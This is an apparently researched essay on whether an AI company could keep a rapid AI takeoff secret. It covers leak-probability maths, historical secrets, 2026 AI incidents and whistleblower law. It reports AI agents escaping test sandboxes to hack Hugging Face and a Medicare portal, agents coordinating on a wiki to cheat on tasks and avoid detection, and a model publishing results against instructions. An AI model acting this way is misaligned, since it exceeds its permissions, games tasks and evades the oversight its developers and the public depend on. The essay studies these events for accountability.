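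Kokotajlo argues that secrecy is unsafe, first because so few people would be checking the work. In a secret project, a few dozen people would have to judge whether the newest AI could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their worries to act on. Some failures lead an AI to hide the problem from its makers, and he thinks one such failure could be catastrophic once the AI is more capable than they are. He compares the situation to the Manhattan Project, where physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, did the calculations and concluded that it would not. He expects arguments with similar stakes inside AI companies, but with fewer calculations and more speculation. He estimates that letting outside scientists in would put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower on the problem.

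He also calls secrecy unethical, since even a perfectly obedient AI would give its few controllers unprecedented power over people who had no say. He wants the public to know what the latest systems can do, though he doesn't want companies to publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He also wants chief executives to promise now that they will not train human-level AI in secret.

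The forum post also gives a reason against disclosure, which is that news of an intelligence explosion might make competitors redouble their efforts. This depends on whether they can do more than they already are. AI companies already spend close to what they can raise, but a confirmed takeoff would surely lead investors to give them more, and it might bring in governments that had stayed out. The race could therefore speed up somewhat. That harm seems smaller than the benefit of having many more people check the AI, unless the secret project would have used its lead to slow down and be careful.

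### The forum's objections

One commenter on the forum post doubted that AI would make a sudden jump rather than accelerate steadily. The post's author replied that progress would look smooth inside the company and sudden outside it if the company kept releasing models at the usual intervals while capabilities grew faster. This follows from the same arithmetic as the hidden lead. But outsiders would notice such large jumps between models, so the company would also have to hold back its best ones or weaken them before release.

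The same commenter expected competition to make secrecy harder. Cheap models can do much of what expensive ones do, which reduces the reward for a lead, and any sudden gains would probably go to the largest companies, leaving governments only one or two firms to watch. That would help governments, which can send people to a company, more than it would help the public. Competition also does less to prevent secrecy when one company is far enough ahead. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain announces its achievement in July, after its rivals have nearly matched what it had in January, and it could have waited longer if they had been further behind.

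The evidence so far favours openness, as the commenter also thought, but it comes from years when companies needed human researchers and customers' money. The argument for a secret explosion is that companies will soon need both much less.

Another objection in the post is that a company might need millions of customer conversations to train a powerful model, and so could not keep the model secret. Kokotajlo lists this as one way his prediction could fail. In *AI 2027*, however, Agent-2 learns from computer-generated data, simulated tasks and recordings of paid workers. For an AI meant to do AI research, the company's own work is probably better training material than customers' requests.

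### How many people would have to know?

Many people doubt that a takeoff could stay secret because a big project needs hundreds of people, and AI company employees are not known for their discretion. According to the forum post, fewer people would need to know if AIs replaced some of the staff ("three can keep a secret if two are AIs").

The post asks the reader to imagine a secret military project in North Korea, whose staff can't leave for years, take regular polygraph tests and know that someone monitors every conversation. Such measures cost much less with AI workers than with people, because the company can record everything an AI reads and writes, and erase its memory afterwards. The post suggests that a company could move many of its junior researchers to other teams and replace them with AI, so that no sudden wave of departures reveals the project. AI could then watch the remaining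 employees' computers, pick out likely whistleblowers, and give each person only the information that a task requires.

A simple formula shows how much difference the size of the group makes:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − exp(−*N* × *p* × *t*)

Here *N* is the number of people who know, *p* is the rate at which each of them leaks per year, and *t* is the time in years. Their product, *Npt*, is the expected number of leaks. If people leak independently, the chance of no leak is e^(−*Npt*).

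Suppose *p* is 1%. A thousand people keeping a secret for a year should produce ten leaks, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99%. Thirty people keeping it for six months should produce 0.15 leaks, and the chance of at least one is only about 14%. Most of the difference comes from the smaller group, but the shorter time also helps, which is partly why a hard takeoff is easier to hide than a slow one.

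So the forum post is right that AI labour could make secrecy much easier, but more than thirty people would probably know. If the company briefs thirty officials, the chance of a leak rises to 26%. With another ninety people from security, finance, legal and the board, it reaches 53%. Reassigned researchers would also know that something had taken over their old jobs.

Keeping the secret among fewer people would also slow the company's research. In *AI 2027*, removing OpenBrain's human researchers in June would still slow research by half. Real companies depend on people far more, because AI still leads only a minority of their research.

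People who aren't in on a secret can also stumble on it. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) discusses three famous American cases and cites the philosopher M Dentith's observation that none of the whistleblowers had been a conspirator. Edward Snowden was outside the plan when he came across the National Security Agency's mass surveillance. Peter Buxtun learned through his job at the Public Health Service that its doctors were withholding treatment from Black men with syphilis in the Tuskegee study. Frederic Whitehurst discovered fraud at the FBI's laboratory but had taken no part in it. For an AI company, *N* should therefore include colleagues close enough to notice something.

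The AI systems would also have information about the takeoff, and there might be hundreds of thousands of copies. But copies of one model share the same training, so unlike independent people, they would tend to make the same choice about whether to reveal it. Kokotajlo lists as an open question whether companies should build AI that would alert the public or the government if its makers began acting badly, but a company planning a secret takeoff would presumably decide against it.

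### How often do people leak?

Nobody has measured *p* for AI companies, and the 1% above is an assumption. The best-known attempt to estimate it for any large secret is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), by the physicist David Robert Grimes. He used the same three cases and assumed that each had reached a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out.

For the surveillance programme, he assumed 30,000 people over six years, which gives about four leaks per million people per year. The Tuskegee study, with 6,700 people over 25 years, gives nearly the same rate. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gives about 250 leaks per million people per year. Even this highest estimate is a fortieth of the 1% assumed above.

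These rates are almost certainly too low. Grimes counted the whole staff of the National Security Agency as conspirators, though he admits that far fewer would have known. He wanted estimates that favoured the conspirators because he was trying to show that even then a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure would come out. That was reasonable for his purpose, but it makes the figures a poor guide to how often people leak. Robbins says in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (2017) that the number who knew could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. With 30 people instead of 30,000, the surveillance case gives a rate of about 0.4% a year. The FBI case gives the same rate if only the laboratory's 28 hair analysts are counted.

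Hagen and Robbins also object that all three secrets in the sample came out. Secrets that were kept are necessarily missing, and including them would lower the estimate. The two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows how much the missing secrets would change it.

| Leak rate per person per year | 1,000 people, one year | 300 people, six months | 30 people, six months |
|---|---|---|---|
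| 0.0004% (Grimes's lowest) | 0.4% | 0.06% | 0.006% |
| 0.025% (Grimes's highest) | 22% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 0.4% (smaller circles) | 98% | 45% | 6% |
| 1% (assumed) | over 99.99% | 78% | 14% |

The rates for an AI company are probably in the lower half of the table. Grimes's cases involved government employees, two of the three in security or law enforcement, where keeping secrets is part of the job and some disclosures can lead to prison. By contrast, *AI 2027* points out that AI researchers go to parties with people from rival companies and sometimes share houses with them.

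Grimes's mathematics has problems too. Robbins noticed that his curves for a shrinking group fell over time, as if an exposed secret could become secret again. Grimes fixed this in *Correction* (2016), and it did not affect his main conclusions, which assumed a constant number of people. But his formula still treats the chance that at least one person leaks in a year as the expected number of leaks, which can then never exceed one. As a result, it gives at most a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, however many people know. A moon-landing hoax with 411,000 participants takes 3.7 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure in his model, but only 1.8 years with the simpler formula. The two formulas give nearly the same results for small groups, but his would badly understate the risk to a company that told thousands of talkative employees about a takeoff.

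### When a leak is not enough

The formula counts leaks, but the public learns only if people believe them. Hagen shows that people often don't. In 2006, the AT&T technician Mark Klein described his company's cooperation with the National Security Agency. Two agency employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also spoke out, but little changed until Snowden produced documents. The Tuskegee doctors published their results in medical journals for years, and Buxtun tried several times to draw attention to the study before he succeeded.

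News of a takeoff would be easy to dismiss, because AI companies and their staff often make dramatic statements. According to the forum post, people would probably brush aside an employee who announced that the company's AI was massively speeding up research. A commenter thought that a whistleblower would need logs of the AI at work, examples of its research or a lot of internal correspondence. Another pointed out that a company could spread false leaks so that nobody would believe a true one.

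If only one leak in four convinces people, the chance of effective exposure falls from 14% to about 4% for thirty people over six months. For a thousand people over a year, it is still 92%. A small group produces fewer leaks, and there may be nobody else who can confirm one. A leak may also be believed too late. Whitehurst waited ten years for vindication, and a takeoff would be over long before that.

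### Leaks come in clusters

Grimes restated his model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), where he treats each leak as independent of earlier ones. This simplifies the mathematics, but employees of one company have the same bosses, hear the same rumours and react to the same crises.

Suppose that nine companies in ten have contented staff, each with a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, and the tenth has staff in revolt, each with a 9.1% chance. The average is still 1%. But the chance that at least one of a thousand people leaks within a year falls from near certainty to 67%, and the chance that at least one of thirty people leaks within six months falls from 14% to 9%. Clustering leakers in the same companies makes secrets safer on average, because many of the leaks happen at a company whose secret is already out. A large staff therefore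 makes a leak less certain than the simple formula implies. If a company has hired carefully, or has convinced everyone that silence protects the country, a thousand people may all keep quiet.

A takeoff might also upset employees enough to make them more likely to leak. In *AI 2027*, the leak comes after OpenBrain's safety researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company and fail to get it switched off. It happens even though the company had already pushed out employees sympathetic to AI safety for fear that they would talk.

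### Two old secrets

A project can stay hidden from voters and most of their representatives while a foreign rival follows it closely. The Manhattan Project employed around 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom didn't know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. The American public found out when the United States bombed Hiroshima. Kokotajlo notes that the project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding, though they told a few senior members in 1944. They failed to hide it from the Soviet Union, which had spies at Los Alamos. Flerov had also inferred the project's existence from the missing physics papers. Stalin knew about the bomb well before Harry Truman, who learned the details only on becoming President.

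Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, kept a smaller secret for much longer. One of its researchers, James Ellis, worked out by 1970 that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974, and GCHQ made the work public in 1997. If each person who knew had a 1% chance of leaking each year, even ten people would have had only about a 9% chance of keeping Cocks's discovery quiet for those 24 years. This suggests that professional secret-keepers probably leak much less often than that, and an AI company that adopted their habits might too.

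GCHQ lost its lead despite its silence. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and three researchers at MIT rediscovered Cocks's method in 1977. Competitors could match an AI company's secret breakthrough much sooner. *AI 2027* imagines OpenBrain's competitors only three to nine months behind. When one of them announced the same breakthrough, the public would learn what AI could do, but not that another company had got there months earlier and had been moving faster ever since.

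## How have hidden events at AI companies come to light so far?

Most of the known cases date from the summer and autumn of 2026, when the public learned that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests and training. None of these events was a takeoff, but they show how long something can stay unknown outside an AI company. The delays range from a week to more than a year.

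### Hugging Face announces a break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack ran from July 9 to July 13, according to a timeline in Fortune (2026). Hugging Face detected the attack itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that an AI agent had run it from start to finish. By then the company had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible, or even whether it was a commercial model or one that anyone can download.

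OpenAI also did not know at first that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). On July 16 it contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI. On July 19 it traced a break-in on its own systems to the same hacking tests. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that its own models were the intruder. It told the public on July 21.

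The public waited a week to hear of the attack and twelve days to hear whose AI was responsible. People familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI noticed the break-in only after the FBI had heard about it, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. A government can therefore learn of an event before the company responsible does, though without knowing which company that is. OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to act on warning signs weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

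The details took longer to come out. Fortune reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions at a round table on July 23. The company promised a technical report once it had finished its review, and had released it by late August. Outsiders did not have to rely entirely on that report, because Hugging Face had its own log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

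Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that one of the models involved in the incident announced on July 21 was "an even more capable pre-release model" than GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's best public model. The public heard about the pre-release model because it had broken into somebody else's computers.

### Medicare misses one

Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, did not know that an OpenAI agent had broken into its statistics portal until OpenAI told it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

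The breach happened early on June 19, Australian time, while an internal agent was researching medical spending. OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On September 10 the company emailed a mailbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff checked it once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, and saw the email the following afternoon. On September 15 the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cybersecurity.

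Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office found out nine days after the email arrived. He announced the breach in New York on September 24, Australian time, and said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The announcement came 97 days after the breach. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It then took at least 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The Australian government knew about the breach for the last 14 days before the announcement.

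The last 43 days are a better guide to a takeoff than the first 54, because researchers would probably notice a takeoff in their daily work, and the 43 days measure how long the news took to spread once somebody knew it. News of a takeoff may take longer, because Australia was the injured party and had little reason to keep quiet. Its officials worried in their messages that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

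### Researchers go looking

In late August, researchers searching the internet for signs of AI agents acting without permission found more than 15,000 edits by agents on a German wiki for programmers, as Reuters reported in NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. The agents had been using the site as a message board since May to share ways to cheat on tasks and avoid detection. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), so the activity was easy to spot for anyone who looked.

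The site's moderator began deleting pages in June, but the link to OpenAI became public only in September. The researchers made the connection through usernames such as "OpenAIResearcher", server logs that pointed to a cloud service OpenAI sometimes uses, and repeated later visits to the wiki by OpenAI employees.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks about agents' misuse of a German wiki. The company acknowledged the episode on September 5, the day after the researchers published, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents' misuse of German wiki* (2026). It later said it had not disclosed the activity because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Four people also told Reuters that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen its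 investigation. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation.

### Britain watches its own computers

In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models under voluntary agreements with their makers, disclosed a case it had discovered itself because the agents were running on its own systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving those systems on July 28, during a test of hacking ability.

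Shivam reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that the team contained the problem within about an hour. AISI had run the test 122 times since July 25. In ten of those runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI told the public on August 4, a week after its team noticed. Anthropic and OpenAI then published their own statements. Anthropic said it was working with AISI to obtain more details, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI, Anthropic model implicated in new security breaches during tests*. Unusually, a government had information about a company's model that the company had to request.

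This route to disclosure depends on companies handing over their models. In September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). AISI had access to Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because the companies chose to share them. The institute could not have caught anything that a model did only inside the company that made it.

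### When nobody outside is hurt

On July 20, the day before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, it disclosed that it had taken an unreleased model out of internal use over safety concerns. Among other things, the model had posted its test results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code, despite instructions to keep them private. The disclosure came at least ten weeks after the GitHub incident, according to Transformer. OpenAI improved its safeguards and later resumed using the model internally.

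The same model had made headlines in May for its mathematics, so OpenAI told the public about the model's abilities about two months before disclosing how it had behaved. A company in a takeoff could likewise publish impressive results without revealing where they came from or how fast they were arriving.

The public first learned of Claude Mythos through an apparently accidental leak. In late March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of the model in a publicly searchable data store. The draft described Mythos as the most powerful model the company had developed. Anthropic blamed human error, confirmed that it was testing the model, and officially announced it in April.

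An older case stayed hidden much longer. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of employees' discussions about the company's technology. Executives told staff and the board that April. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed he was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. The public found out in July 2024, when insiders described the breach to The New York Times. Victims of a breach, as OpenAI was here, often have their own reasons not to disclose it.

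Even a company's board can learn late about what the company is doing. Helen Toner, lead author of *When AI Builds AI*, sat on OpenAI's board when the company launched ChatGPT in November 2022. She said in 2024 that the board had learned of the launch from Twitter. OpenAI may have been careless, since it thought of ChatGPT as a modest research preview and was surprised by its success. But a takeoff might also begin with something managers didn't think worth mentioning to the board.

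### OpenAI's own reports

After the wiki episode, OpenAI promised to disclose more, and on September 16 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment staff decide whether to publish it. A case need not have harmed anyone or be part of a wider pattern, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026).

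How soon OpenAI publishes a report depends on how complex the case is. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives targets of six business days for cases that are ready to publish and twelve for those that need a little more investigation. Complex cases, including those that affect other organisations, have no fixed timetable, though OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible.

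The public therefore has no deadline to hold OpenAI to in the most important cases. The Hugging Face breach would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare breach probably went on the slow track too. By September 16, OpenAI had known about it for a month and had emailed Australia six days earlier, but none of the six reports appeared to mention it.

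*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed 19 rogue AI incidents by October 16, most of them from May or June. The company had added four that week, all from June, and had learned of three of them only in August or September. It disclosed newer incidents faster, and one from October 6 was public within ten days.

When OpenAI announced the framework, it argued that outsiders need evidence they can check without relying on the companies, Khaleej Times reported. OpenAI's reports only partly provide this. Readers can compare OpenAI's account with a victim's records if the victim kept some, as Hugging Face and the Australian government did. For most of the other cases, OpenAI's account is the only evidence. One of the four October reports describes an agent that downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website. OpenAI did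 not name the website, so people in the affected country could not ask their officials about it.

The reports also can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen. OpenAI warned that they were not a complete list and did not show how common misalignment was, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach*. Most of the 19 cases come from May and June, but this may reflect which logs the company had searched more than when its models misbehaved. The date of the earliest case is also unclear. Forlini puts it in January 2026, but Global News dates one of the September reports to October 2025.

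The framework covers only misbehaviour, which is its main problem when it comes to a takeoff. If a company's models made its research ten times faster and followed every instruction, there would be nothing to report under it.

### Do victims bring events to light?

| Event | Who noticed first | When a government learned | When the public learned | How it came out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
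| Hacker enters OpenAI's messaging system, early 2023 | OpenAI | No known notice before the press report | July 2024 | Insiders told a newspaper | Over 14 months |
| Anthropic tests Claude Mythos, early 2026 | Anthropic | Unclear | Late March 2026 | Draft left online by mistake | Unknown |
| Unreleased OpenAI model posts test results, by mid-May 2026 | Apparently OpenAI | Unclear | July 20 | OpenAI chose to say so | At least 10 weeks |
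| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki, from May 2026 | The site's moderator, without knowing the source | Unclear | September 4 | Outside researchers | 3 to 4 months |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal, June 19, 2026 | OpenAI | September 10 | September 24 | OpenAI told Australia, which told the public | 97 days |
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face, July 9, 2026 | Hugging Face | By July 16 | July 16 (OpenAI's role: July 21) | The victim | 7 days (OpenAI's role: 12) |
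| Agents act against real targets in UK tests, from July 25, 2026 | AISI | July 28 | August 4 | The government tester | 10 days |

Only some of these cases fit a simple rule. Under that rule, an event with an outside victim comes out through the victim, and an event without one comes out only if the company or an employee decides to reveal it. Hugging Face and the withdrawn model fit, but the victim in the Medicare portal case noticed nothing, the wiki's moderator could see the pages without knowing who was behind them, and the Mythos draft came out although nobody had decided to publish it.

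Even when an event has a victim, it comes to light this way only if it leaves a trace outside the company, somebody notices the trace, and somebody works out where it came from. If each step had an even chance of success, only one event in eight would come to light this way. Hugging Face noticed the trace within days but needed OpenAI to work out where it came from.

The cases also depend on one another. Within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds the Chinese company Moonshot AI to the list and notes that all three reported their incidents months after they happened. OpenAI also set up its disclosures page after the attack, and the search through old logs that uncovered the Medicare breach was probably part of the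 same response. If Hugging Face had missed the intruder that weekend, several of the other cases might still be secret.

### What kind of event is a takeoff?

A software explosion would mostly resemble the case of the withdrawn model. The research would run on the company's own chips and there would be no injured party to report it, so the public would have to learn of it from the company, an insider or a mistake. The withdrawn model took at least ten weeks to become public. If capability were growing at ten times its old pace, the company would make about two years of normal progress during a ten-week delay.

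Automated researchers might still cause trouble outside the company, as the models that broke into Hugging Face did, and so reveal that something new existed. Discovery of this kind may be becoming less likely. Forlini reports that OpenAI has blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which makes everyone safer but leaves fewer outsiders able to notice anything. More capable agents might also leave less evidence than these did. Most of the actions in the Hugging Face attack failed, and the agents on the wiki gave themselves names that pointed to OpenAI.

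Like Grimes's three cases, the table includes only secrets that came out. Suppose that AI companies had twenty hidden events in a year, and that ten came out after an average of three months and ten never did. Anyone studying the known ten would conclude that secrets at AI companies last about three months. Recent delays are also bound to look short, because an event from June 2026 that is public by early December cannot have stayed hidden for more than six months, while other events from that June may not come out until 2028.

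The sample is also heavily weighted towards OpenAI, which may have had more incidents than its rivals or may have searched harder and published more. A company that never looked through its logs would have no incidents to report, even if some had occurred.

The known cases could understate how likely employees would be to reveal a takeoff, because a takeoff would give them a much stronger reason to talk. Few would risk their careers over an agent that edited a disused wiki. In this table, insiders were the first to make an event public only once, with the 2023 breach, and that took more than a year.

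## Would employees speak up?

An employee who saw a takeoff begin could lawfully express alarm in public, but would probably break a contract by disclosing what they had seen. So far, more than a thousand AI company employees have signed a public warning and several have resigned in protest, but hardly any have disclosed, under their own names, a specific fact that their employer wanted to keep secret.

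### What an employee stands to lose

Confidentiality agreements forbid staff from revealing a company's internal information. Non-disparagement agreements forbid criticism, even if it is based entirely on public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, which put nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms.

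That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They added that whistleblower law was little help because it protected people who reported illegal acts, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

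OpenAI's decision not to enforce its non-disparagement agreements made it safer for former employees to criticize the company, but left their ordinary confidentiality duties in place. A former researcher can write that a company is reckless, but would breach those duties by revealing, for example, that its newest model had designed its own successor in nine days.

Money also discourages people from leaving. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, over time, and employees who leave early lose any that haven't vested. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his equity was due to vest, according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* A takeoff could make such shares enormously valuable, so employees would give up the most money by leaving just when a warning was most important.

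Staff who stay and object may lose their jobs. In January, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in a case like this, and that coworkers decide for themselves why the person was fired.

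Trade-secret law adds another risk. A company's research speed could count as a trade secret if the company takes care to hide it and it is valuable partly because rivals don't know it. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets an employee disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. This immunity doesn't cover telling a journalist. The company could sue an employee who did so, though criminal charges seem unlikely because prosecutors would have to show that the employee intended someone other than the owner to profit.

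### Why a lawful danger is hard to report

No American law forbids a company from making its research ten times faster, so an employee who reported a takeoff might have no illegal act to report. California's general whistleblower law covers only reports of lawbreaking. Most states have similar rules, although New York also protects people who report some dangers to public health and safety. A federal law protects people who report a "substantial and specific" danger, but it covers only government employees. A civil servant briefed by the company about a takeoff could therefore have better protection than the researcher who discovered it.

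California's SB 53, passed in 2025, partly fills this gap. It protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the company punishes one of them and the employee shows that the report contributed to the decision, the company must prove that it would have done the same without the report.

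It is unclear who is covered by SB 53's whistleblower protections. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that a broad reading could cover anyone responsible for information security, while a narrow one could cover only part of the safety team. The narrow reading would exclude researchers who train models, who might be the first to notice a takeoff. Contractors are not covered on any ordinary reading, because lawmakers removed them from the bill's protections, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

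The danger must also count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve an AI helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, thinks the law's protections could apply to automated AI research if an employee reasonably believed that it created such a danger. But rapid AI progress alone doesn't qualify. An employee would also have a weak case if they feared, even with good reason, that a perfectly obedient AI would give three executives control of the country.

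Employees would find it easier to report a company that lied, because SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. They would have less to report if the company stayed silent. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* gives the clause that preserves every employee's right to report violations, whether or not they count as "covered employees" under the law.

The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A whistleblower can also sue for damages, which would probably deter a company more than the fine.

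### Europe, the stock market and Congress

In November 2025 the European Union opened an online channel where people can report breaches of its AI Act, anonymously if they wish. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report these breaches. It also covers contractors and relatives, which would matter in the San Francisco area, where spouses often both work in AI, according to LawAI. In some emergencies it protects people who go to the press. But a report has to concern a breach, and the directive gives little practical help to someone whose employer is in California.

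Securities law may fit a secret takeoff better than any law written for AI, because a company can legally speed up its research but can't legally mislead investors about it. Suppose a company seeking to sell shares wrote that AI had only modestly helped its research, while its staff could see that progress had sped up tenfold. An employee could report the statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to block such reports. The SEC can also pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in a successful case with penalties above $1 million. The SEC would then know that something was wrong with the filing, but its lawyers and accountants have no particular ability to respond to a takeoff.

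The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would offer much broader protection if it became law. It covers reports that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. Current and former employees and contractors could go to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own superiors, and no contract could waive their rights. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay.

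Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in late September he tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The bill has sponsors from both parties, so the change of control won't necessarily hurt it.

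| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covered employees | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors | In force |
| California's general law | All employees | Illegal acts | Government, superiors | In force |
| EU directive | Workers, contractors, relatives | Breaches of the AI Act | Authorities, sometimes the press | In force |
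| US securities rules | People who report to the SEC | Breaches of securities law | SEC | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors, current or former | Federal offences, security lapses, neglected dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, superiors | Pending |

Under all the American laws in the table, employees' reports would go to officials first. California exempts SB 53 whistleblower reports from its public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of these reports, but it can include only anonymous, combined information. If an employee reported a takeoff in February 2027, the public might learn the following January that the state had reviewed a report.

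### What insiders have said

In July 2026, employees of several frontier developers signed a statement warning that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work. Field counts 1,224 signatories, and Nolan puts the number above 1,300 in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

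Signing took little courage, since Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed and both companies endorsed the statement. The statement was useful evidence that people close to the technology took automated research seriously. But the Institute for Progress notes that the signatories gave no specific justification for their claims. They didn't say how fast any company's models were improving, so nobody could use the statement to distinguish a takeoff from ordinary progress.

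Coxon's resignation on September 8 had a much larger audience. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic and accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned.

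These are remarkable things for current employees to say about their employer's product, but they are judgements. Hubinger comes closest to describing a takeoff in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), where he worries about recursive self-improvement happening faster than expected. He adds that Anthropic had already said so.

Two Google DeepMind researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, announced their departures shortly afterwards. As quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, they too relied on incidents already public, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The most useful new fact that week came from a company, OpenAI, which told reporters on the day of Coxon's post that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra eleven days earlier, on August 28.

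General warnings can still change what people do. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause it. But frequent warnings make news of a real takeoff easier to dismiss. Mrinank Sharma wrote that the "world is in peril" when he left Anthropic in February. Someone who had just watched a model improve a hundredfold might give a similarly general warning to stay within the law.

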